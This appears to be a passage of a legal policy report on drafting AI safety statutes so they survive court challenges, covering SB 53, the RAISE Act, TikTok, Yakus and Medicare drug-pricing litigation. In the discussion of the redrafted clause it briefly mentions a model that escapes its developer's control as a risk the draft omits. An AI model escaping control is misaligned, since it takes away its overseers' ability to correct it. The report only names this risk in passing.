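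According to the American Public Power Association, the EPA had published the power-plant rule on 9 May 2024, about 13 months before that work would start. Kavanaugh cared about when companies had to start preparing, not only about the final deadline. But because of the lead time, the rule had required little of anyone by January 2025, when a president who opposed it took office. The new EPA soon asked the court to pause the case.

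Lead time helped the challengers to California's climate-risk law, SB 261. The governor signed it in 2023 (Stempel 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). Business groups sued in January 2024, and the first reports were due on 1 January 2026 (Foley & Lardner, *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*). The trial judge refused an injunction in August 2025, but the groups still had time to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit granted one 44 days before the deadline. If the first reports had been due three months after the signing, many companies would have published them long before any appeals court could act.

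A lead period also weakens the case of a challenger that waits too long to sue, as happened to xAI before the trial judge in Minnesota. A well-organized opponent will sue promptly, so a legislature should not add a year to the lead period in the hope of a late challenge. About three months seems a reasonable compromise for a simple reporting duty. Testing that needs new staff and outside evaluators would take longer. These estimates are judgments, since no court has set a safe minimum.

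Staggered dates can avoid part of the dilemma. Under SB 253, Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, the day after the Ninth Circuit's decision. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) confirms that this deadline stood. Scope 3 reports were not due until 2027, so the court could block that contested duty before it applied and leave Scope 1 and 2 reporting in place. The public still lost a lot of information, because Scope 3 often makes up most of a company's emissions.

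Giving a duty a late start date can also be a step toward dropping it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require audits.

### One duty, drafted twice

Suppose a state legislature considers this invented clause in early 2027:

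> Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer shall publish a complete assessment of the catastrophic risks the system poses to society, including risks to public debate, and explain why those risks are acceptable. The penalty is $10 million a day. This law takes effect immediately.

Nearly every phrase gives a challenger something to use.

| Words | Weak point | Likely argument |
|---|---|---|
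| "advanced AI system" | A developer cannot tell whether its system counts | Vagueness |
| "publish a complete assessment" | Leaves no room for secrets | Taking of trade secrets |
| "catastrophic risks ... to society" | No definition or threshold | Vagueness |
| "including risks to public debate" | A politically contested subject | Compelled speech, under strict scrutiny |
| "explain why those risks are acceptable" | Demands an opinion and assumes that the product is dangerous | Compelled speech |
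| "$10 million a day", "immediately" | No time to prepare or to test the law safely in court | Irreparable harm |

A redraft might read:

> (a) Before releasing a covered model, a large developer shall test whether the model can give expert-level help in making a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a cyberattack without human supervision.
>
> (b) Within 15 days after release, the developer shall send the state safety office a list of the tests, their dates and scores, and the safeguards in use. The office shall keep this report confidential.
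>
> (c) Each year the office shall publish its own assessment of these risks, without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
>
> (d) From 1 January 2028, the developer shall also publish the names and dates of its tests and state whether an outside evaluator took part.
>
> (e) The attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.
>
> (f) Subdivisions (a) to (c) apply from 1 July 2027. If a court blocks one subdivision, the others remain in force.

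"Covered model" and "large developer" would have numerical definitions, such as SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

The compelled-speech claim was strong against the original, but in the redraft it applies only to (b) and (d), which require developers to report facts about their own work. It does not apply to (c), because the state is the speaker there. Subdivision (d) is more vulnerable than (b) because it is public, but it takes effect last, and the other subdivisions can operate without it. The takings claim depends on whether the office can keep information confidential.

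Subdivision (a) creates a new problem, because testing costs money that a developer could not recover. A challenger would probably shift its argument from speech to cost and interstate commerce. The state is still better off with the redraft. Suppose it lowers a judge's estimate of the challenger's chances from 70 to 40 percent. Under Posner's inequality, the original should stay in force only if halting it would do at least 2.3 times as much harm as enforcing it. For the redraft, that threshold falls to 0.7 times.

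The redraft serves the safety purpose better in one respect, because the original let a developer write its assessment without running any tests. It serves the public less well because people would not see the scores or the developer's reasons for releasing the model, and the state's assessment could come after several newer models were already on sale. The list of dangers also omits any that the legislature did not think of, including a model that escapes its developer's control. Neither version forbids the release of a model that does badly. Banning such releases would protect people more, but would give developers much more reason to fight the rule.

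### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act actually require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* fall between the two drafts.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests and danger thresholds | The developer | The developer |
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework, plus summaries of its risk assessments and their results for each new model | The same, but the framework must describe its practices "in detail" |
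| What it reports in confidence | Risks from using its models internally, normally every three months; safety incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets and security, with a justification | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Cure period | None | None |
| Severability clause | Yes | Yes |

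The published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the part of both laws most vulnerable to challenge. They call for the kind of judgment that made California's climate-risk reports vulnerable, and the November 2026 decision binds the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53. SB 53 makes a developer describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting thresholds and protecting model weights, without telling it what to conclude. California can reasonably argue that a description of what a company does is more factual than a forecast. That argument is stronger for the framework than for the risk summaries.

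SB 53 moved toward the safer design late in the process. The California Legislature's list of changes shows that lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. New York lawmakers cut their maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. These changes made both laws easier to defend, whether or not lawmakers intended that.

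They also made the laws weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state can see whether a company has posted a framework but has no routine way to check whether the company follows it.

The findings in SB 53 could be stronger. The legislature declared that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them report enough. The voluntary publishing helps the state show that the law's burden is small, though a challenger could reply that it makes the law hardly necessary. The findings mention a state-commissioned expert report and testimony from hearings but describe no incident or test result. The state can offer more evidence in court, although a judge may give less weight to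 reasons the state gives only after someone sues.

Both legislatures also put several duties into a single sentence that requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. If a court objected only to the publication duty, it would have to cut words from the middle of that sentence to keep the other duties. California courts consider, among other things, whether an invalid part is grammatically separate, so putting each duty in its own subdivision would have been safer.

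New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says this limit may help the law withstand legal challenges. The law also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts and pay a share of the new safety office's costs. The statement asks for ordinary business facts, so a free-speech challenge to it looks weak. But if a court exempted one developer, the others would presumably have to pay its share, which would give them another reason to sue.

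All of the developers' duties under the RAISE Act start on 1 January 2027. New York could have started the confidential incident reports earlier and the published risk summaries later. Because both start on the same date, a challenger that wants to stop the summaries has to ask for an order before the incident reports begin, and a judge in a hurry may not separate the two carefully.

The act also appears to contain a small drafting mistake. Its exemption of internal-use risk reports from New York's public records law cites section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. The corresponding reference in California's law, which New York largely copied, is correct. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature must have meant it, and New York's records law separately protects trade secrets. Still, a developer could argue that the mistake puts the confidentiality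 of its reports in doubt, and the legislature could remove that argument by correcting the section number.

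## Setting the terms of court review in the statute

Congress can also decide which court hears a challenge to a federal law, how soon a challenger must file, and what a judge may do before the final ruling. State legislatures have much less say in these matters, because companies usually challenge state laws in federal courts, whose powers Congress controls.

### One court and a short deadline

In April 2024 Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to give up control of TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or maintain the app in the United States. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–50* (2024) allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear a challenge. Challengers had 165 days from enactment to contest the law itself, and they have 90 days to contest any later decision under it.

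Most of the dates below come from the two decisions that upheld the law, the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) and the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

| Date | Event | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | President Biden signs the law | 0 |
| 7 May | TikTok and ByteDance sue | 13 |
| 16 September | D.C. Circuit hears argument | 145 |
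| 6 December | D.C. Circuit upholds the law | 226 |
| 16 December | Challengers ask the Supreme Court for an injunction | 236 |
| 10 January 2025 | Supreme Court hears argument | 261 |
| 17 January | Supreme Court upholds the law | 268 |
| 19 January | The law takes effect | 270 |

No court halted the 2024 law during the litigation. But when President Trump used emergency powers in 2020 to prohibit certain business with TikTok, two trial judges blocked the prohibitions before they took effect. The review clause explains only part of the difference, because those judges thought Trump had exceeded his powers, whereas the 2024 law came from Congress.

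The TikTok law set no date for a ruling, but the judges worked toward the law's effective date, and both sides had asked the D.C. Circuit to rule by 6 December. A general instruction to hurry may achieve less than a fixed date. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, which limited political fundraising, required courts to expedite challenges as much as possible and allowed a direct appeal from a three-judge trial court to the Supreme Court. The case was still not resolved until more than 20 months after the law was signed, partly because the trial judges had to review a huge factual record.

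Appeals courts don't hold trials, so the D.C. Circuit decided the TikTok case from written evidence and found no dispute about any essential fact. A frontier AI law could raise harder factual questions, such as how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. Fast review also limits what a ruling settles. The Supreme Court wrote that the expedited schedule in the TikTok case called for extra caution, and it kept its decision narrow.

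If the statute names one court to hear all challenges, challengers can't choose a friendly one, and trial judges can't issue conflicting rulings as they did on the FTC's non-compete ban. But a mistake by that court is less likely to be corrected, because no other court will disagree with it, and disagreement between appeals courts is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

### A law the president would not enforce

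The courts had not delayed the TikTok law, but President Trump delayed its enforcement for a year. On 20 January 2025, the day after the law took effect, he told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended that instruction several times, including to 16 December 2025 in the White House's *Further Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025). The law allows only one extension, of at most 90 days, and only if the president certifies progress toward a sale.

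The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), 368 days after the law took effect. Some experts still doubted that the deal fully addressed the security concerns behind the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026). American users had lost access to the app for 14 hours.

A review clause offers little protection against an agency's failure to enforce the law. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress could also let private parties enforce a federal AI law, but each would have to show its own injury, and few could show that a missing safety report had injured them.

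### Denying interim relief

Congress went further in the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, which let a new agency cap prices to restrain wartime inflation. A seller who thought a cap was unlawful had 60 days to protest to the agency, and could then go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals and to the Supreme Court. No other court could halt a cap, and the Emergency Court could not do so before its final decision. A seller on trial for breaking a cap could not argue that the cap was invalid.

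The Supreme Court upheld this system in three decisions. It held in *Lockerty v. Phillips* (1943) that the Constitution does not require Congress to give any particular lower court the power to issue injunctions, and in *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944) that Congress could also deny that power to state courts. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a case about beef sold above the legal price, it held that denying interim relief did not violate due process. Congress could reasonably decide that sellers should bear the burden of a possibly invalid price while courts reviewed it, because the alternative was wartime inflation. This judgment resembles the comparison in Posner's inequality, except that Congress made it once for all cases.

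Several features of *Yakus* weaken it as a precedent for an AI law. The justices stressed that the act offered a quick way to challenge a price cap, and they ruled only against people who had neither used it nor shown it to be inadequate. The country was also at war, and the caps did not restrict speech. Justice Wiley Rutledge argued in dissent that any court Congress uses to enforce a law must be able to consider whether the law is constitutional, according to EBSCO's *Yakus v. United States*. Congress softened the system three months later by removing the 60-day limit and giving defendants a way to reach the Emergency Court.

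Speech cases would probably be the hardest. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a government requiring approval before publication must provide a prompt ruling by a judge. If Congress required developers to get a license before publishing a model's weights, and a court treated publication as speech, a ban on interim relief would be very difficult to defend unless the final ruling came quickly.

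A time limit on injunctions is a milder option. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, a preliminary injunction over prison conditions expires after 90 days unless the judge makes the necessary findings and makes the order final. A similar limit for AI rules would still let a judge halt a rule that looked unlawful but would make a 30-month block less likely. A block that long would still be possible, since the Ninth Circuit has allowed judges in prison cases to issue a new injunction when the old one expires.

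### Decisions that courts may not review

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 let Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. Congress barred courts from reviewing several decisions, including which drugs Medicare selects and the maximum price it sets. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Procedure Act (APA) Challenges to the Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* (2024) counts at least ten suits by drug companies and trade groups, starting in June 2023.

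Medicare still selected the first ten drugs in August 2023, announced their prices a year later and applied them from 1 January 2026. In *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat*, Bullock (2026) counts at least 18 decisions against the companies, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear six of their appeals. Medicare estimates that the first ten prices would have saved it about $6 billion in 2023 if they had applied that year, which suggests what an injunction might have cost.

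The bar on review only partly explains why Medicare's negotiated drug prices took effect on time. It did not cover the drug companies' constitutional claims, which failed mainly because companies can choose not to sell to Medicare. Frontier AI developers have no comparable choice about obeying a safety law. The long lead time also helped, since the first prices applied more than 40 months after the law passed. The bar was more useful against narrower claims, such as an argument that a particular drug did not belong on the list.

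Even Medicare's bar on court review has limits. The drugmaker Teva challenged two of Medicare's general rules, and in August the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the bar covers decisions about specific drugs but not the general legal standards behind them. Teva lost its challenge to the rule that treats two versions of a medicine as a single drug, and the court sent its challenge to the other rule back to the trial court. Eight days later, the government argued in the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) that the bar still blocks a similar claim by another company, AbbVie.

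Congress could write a similar bar into an AI law. It could block court challenges to a regulator's finding that a certain model can carry out cyberattacks, while still letting developers contest the regulator's general definition of a dangerous capability. Constitutional claims are harder to exclude. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a suit by a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court said Congress must be explicit if it wants to bar such claims, and that a complete bar would raise a serious constitutional question.

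Slow review burdens the challenger when nobody halts the law. Merck brought the first suit in June 2023, and a trial judge did not reject it until 24 August 2026 (Foretek, 2026, *Merck Loses HHS Suit Over Medicare Drug Price Program*). The negotiated prices had applied for nearly eight months by then. If Merck had been right, it would have spent more than three years taking part in an unlawful program.

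### Challenges that come later

A short deadline is worth less if a company can raise the same objection years afterward. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make that easier.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) affects rules from the FCC, which may write an AI disclosure standard. The Hobbs Act gives anyone who wants to challenge an FCC order before enforcement 60 days to do so in a federal appeals court. Many courts used to treat the FCC's interpretation of the law as binding after that deadline. In *McLaughlin*, a clinic had sued a company over unwanted faxes, and the lower courts followed an FCC ruling that undercut the clinic's case. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) explains that trial judges in enforcement cases may now decide for themselves whether the agency read the statute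 correctly. Lerman Senter, a communications law firm, points out that this applies even if an appeals court has already upheld the agency's reading.

The 60-day limit therefore still applies to attempts to block an FCC rule before anyone enforces it, but a developer that missed the deadline and was later sued for violating the rule could argue that the FCC had misread the statute. States could probably use the decision too. If a state sued a developer under the state's AI law and the developer argued that an FCC standard overrode that law, the state could ask the trial judge to find that the FCC had no power to override it. Congress can bar such arguments if it does so expressly in the statute, as it did in the Clean Water Act.

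The second decision, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), concerns the ordinary six-year deadline for suing the federal government. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and sued in 2021 over a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. In August 2025 a trial judge struck down the rule, which the D.C. Circuit had upheld in 2014, but put his ruling on hold during the appeal.

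Under that deadline, a developer founded in 2033 could challenge a 2027 AI rule until 2039. New developers appear often, so no AI rule would ever be entirely safe from challenge. The statute can prevent this by counting the deadline from the date of the rule, as the TikTok law and the Hobbs Act do.

### Why states cannot use most of these tools

A state legislature can write procedural rules for its own courts, but a company that objects to an AI law on federal constitutional grounds can sue in federal court. The state cannot tell a federal judge when to rule, and it cannot forbid the judge from issuing an injunction. It also cannot set a special short deadline for filing these federal claims, because federal courts borrow the state's general deadline for personal injury suits, which is usually at least two years.

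| Tool | Congress, for a federal law | State legislature, for a suit in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| One court for all challenges | Yes | No |
| Short filing deadline | Yes | No |
| Faster rulings | Yes, by giving cases priority | No, though the attorney general can ask for a fast schedule |
| Limits on interim relief | Yes, if review is adequate and prompt | No |
| Bar on review | Yes for many claims, doubtful for constitutional ones | No |

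California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore have none of the protection that Congress gave the TikTok law.

Texas got around this in 2021 with an abortion law, SB 8, that prohibited state officials from enforcing it and instead let private people sue anyone who performed an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, for at least $10,000. Clinics could not use *Ex parte Young* in the usual way because almost no official had enforcement powers for a court to block. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed only a narrow suit against licensing officials, which the Texas Supreme Court ended in March 2022. A state could copy this design for an AI safety law, but private people seldom know whether a developer has tested its model or secured its weights. Developers would also face suits in many courts before any judge had decided whether the law was valid, and other states could use the same design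 against any right they disliked.

Congress could protect state laws from early injunctions, as it has done before. In 1910, two years after *Ex parte Young*, it began requiring three judges to hear certain requests for interim injunctions against state statutes, a rule it mostly repealed in 1976. Since 1937, the Tax Injunction Act has kept federal trial courts from halting state taxes when state courts offer an adequate remedy. Similar protection for state AI laws looks unlikely soon because Congress is stalled on AI and the administration is trying to override those laws.

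For now, a state's best option is probably Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It lets a judge combine the hearing on a preliminary injunction with the trial, so that the first ruling is also the final one. The attorney general can ask for this and offer in return not to enforce the law until a fixed date, but the judge can refuse. Colorado's agreement with xAI has no such date. Combining the hearing and trial works best when the dispute is mostly about law, as it is with many disclosure duties.

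### Rules that skip the public comment period

A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting a final one. The APA lets it skip these steps for "good cause", for example when waiting would be impracticable. The agency then often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before comments arrive and can change afterward. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies had adopted about 35 percent of major rules in the preceding years without publishing a proposal.

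An agency that skips public notice and comment saves months, but challengers can then also argue that it lacked good cause to do so. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit threw out an interim rule on captioned phones for people with hearing loss. The FCC had feared that the fund paying for the captions would run out, but it had not shown that this was about to happen.

The Supreme Court was more lenient in January 2022, when it voted five to four to allow a vaccine rule for health workers on the same day that it halted OSHA's vaccination standard. Medicare's agency had issued the rule for health workers without taking comments first, and the majority accepted that the agency needed it before the winter. The majority also thought that the statute clearly covered health and safety in hospitals. An agency that acted after an AI incident could perhaps show similar urgency,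 but it would have trouble pointing to a statute that clear.

Congress can block claims that an agency skipped required rulemaking by exempting the agency in the statute. For example, it told Medicare to run the first three years of drug price negotiation through guidance instead of ordinary rulemaking. In June 2026, Medicare proposed moving much of that guidance into regular rules starting in 2029. Bullock argues that the fuller record from rulemaking will make Medicare's decisions harder to overturn, but will also let companies challenge any inadequate response to their comments, which is how the EPA lost in *Ohio*.

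### The European Union and Amazon's advertisements

In the European Union, as in the United States, a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a measure. A company has to ask for a suspension and show that it has an arguable case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the interest in applying the measure immediately. The test resembles *Winter*, but EU judges treat financial loss differently. They rarely consider it irreparable, because a company can seek compensation later, and uncertainty about getting that compensation is not enough to make the loss irreparable.

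Amazon's challenge to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, shows how the last condition can decide a case. The act requires very large platforms to publish a searchable repository of the advertisements they carry, showing who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. In April 2023 the European Commission designated Amazon's store as such a platform. Amazon sued in July, and in September the president of the General Court, the EU's lower court, suspended the duty to publish the repository, though Amazon still had to compile it.

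The vice-president of the EU's higher court, the Court of Justice, reversed that order on 27 March 2024 in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). He agreed that Amazon had an arguable case and that publication would do it serious and irreparable harm, because nobody could find out who had read its business secrets or work out what that had cost. But he refused the suspension.

He relied mainly on the limited harm to Amazon and the possible effects of delay. Advertising brought in only 7 percent of Amazon's revenue, and the company had not shown a threat to its existence or long-term development. If it eventually won, it could stop publishing, so winning would still have value. But a suspension could delay the law's aims for several years and leave a risk to people's fundamental rights in place. It would also free Amazon from a duty that still bound comparable platforms.

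The first judge's suspension lasted six months. If it had stayed in place until the General Court rejected Amazon's main suit in November 2025, it would have lasted another 20 months.

An American court could have reached the same result, but it would probably have given more weight to the loss of trade secrets, and Amazon would have added a compelled-speech claim. The European order is also only one judge's view of one duty. It is most useful for AI cases because the judge estimated how long the case might take and counted that time as a harm to the public. American judges can do this under the *Winter* test, but they seldom do it so openly.

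The EU treaties also set some of the terms of court review that Congress has to write into each statute. A company normally has about two months to challenge an EU decision, and it must do so in the General Court. The same rules would apply to a frontier developer that objected to a Commission decision under the AI Act. EU legislators can still postpone a law themselves, as they did with the act's high-risk duties.

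### What limits on interim relief can cost

An unlawful rule can do damage that a later ruling cannot repair. In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, which it estimated would cost $9.6 billion a year. No court halted the rule. In June 2015, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered cost before it decided to regulate. By then most plants had already complied or closed, and the companies could not get their money back. The EPA had estimated that the rule would prevent at least 4,200 early deaths a year, so an injunction might have done more harm than the agency's mistake. But opponents of the Clean Power Plan cited the episode in their successful request for a stay eight months later.

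An unlawful AI rule could cause more than financial harm. If Congress wrongly banned the release of some models' weights and allowed no interim relief, researchers and small companies that depended on those models might give up their work before a court struck the ban down. Large developers could wait for a ruling much more easily.

These tools also work for any law. A Congress that wanted to override state safety laws could send every challenge to one court, set a 60-day deadline and forbid interim relief. California would then have to stop enforcing SB 53 while it argued that the federal law was invalid. Supporters of AI safety rules should be wary of making such clauses routine.

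Faster final rulings avoid much of this trade-off. Suppose a law has a 50 percent chance of being valid. Enforcing it costs companies $1 million a month if it is invalid, and halting it costs the public $2 million a month if it is valid. The table gives the expected loss.

| | 30-month case | 9-month case |
|---|---|---|
| The law stays in force during the case | $15 million | $4.5 million |
| A court halts the law during the case | $30 million | $9 million |

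In the slow case, forbidding the injunction saves $15 million overall but makes companies bear all the remaining risk. In the fast case, either choice costs less than the better choice in the slow case. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the extra mistakes judges may make when they hurry. Still, based on them, Congress should probably first try one court, a short filing deadline and an effective date about nine months away, as in the TikTok law. It would then have much less reason to take away a judge's power to halt a rule that looks unlawful.
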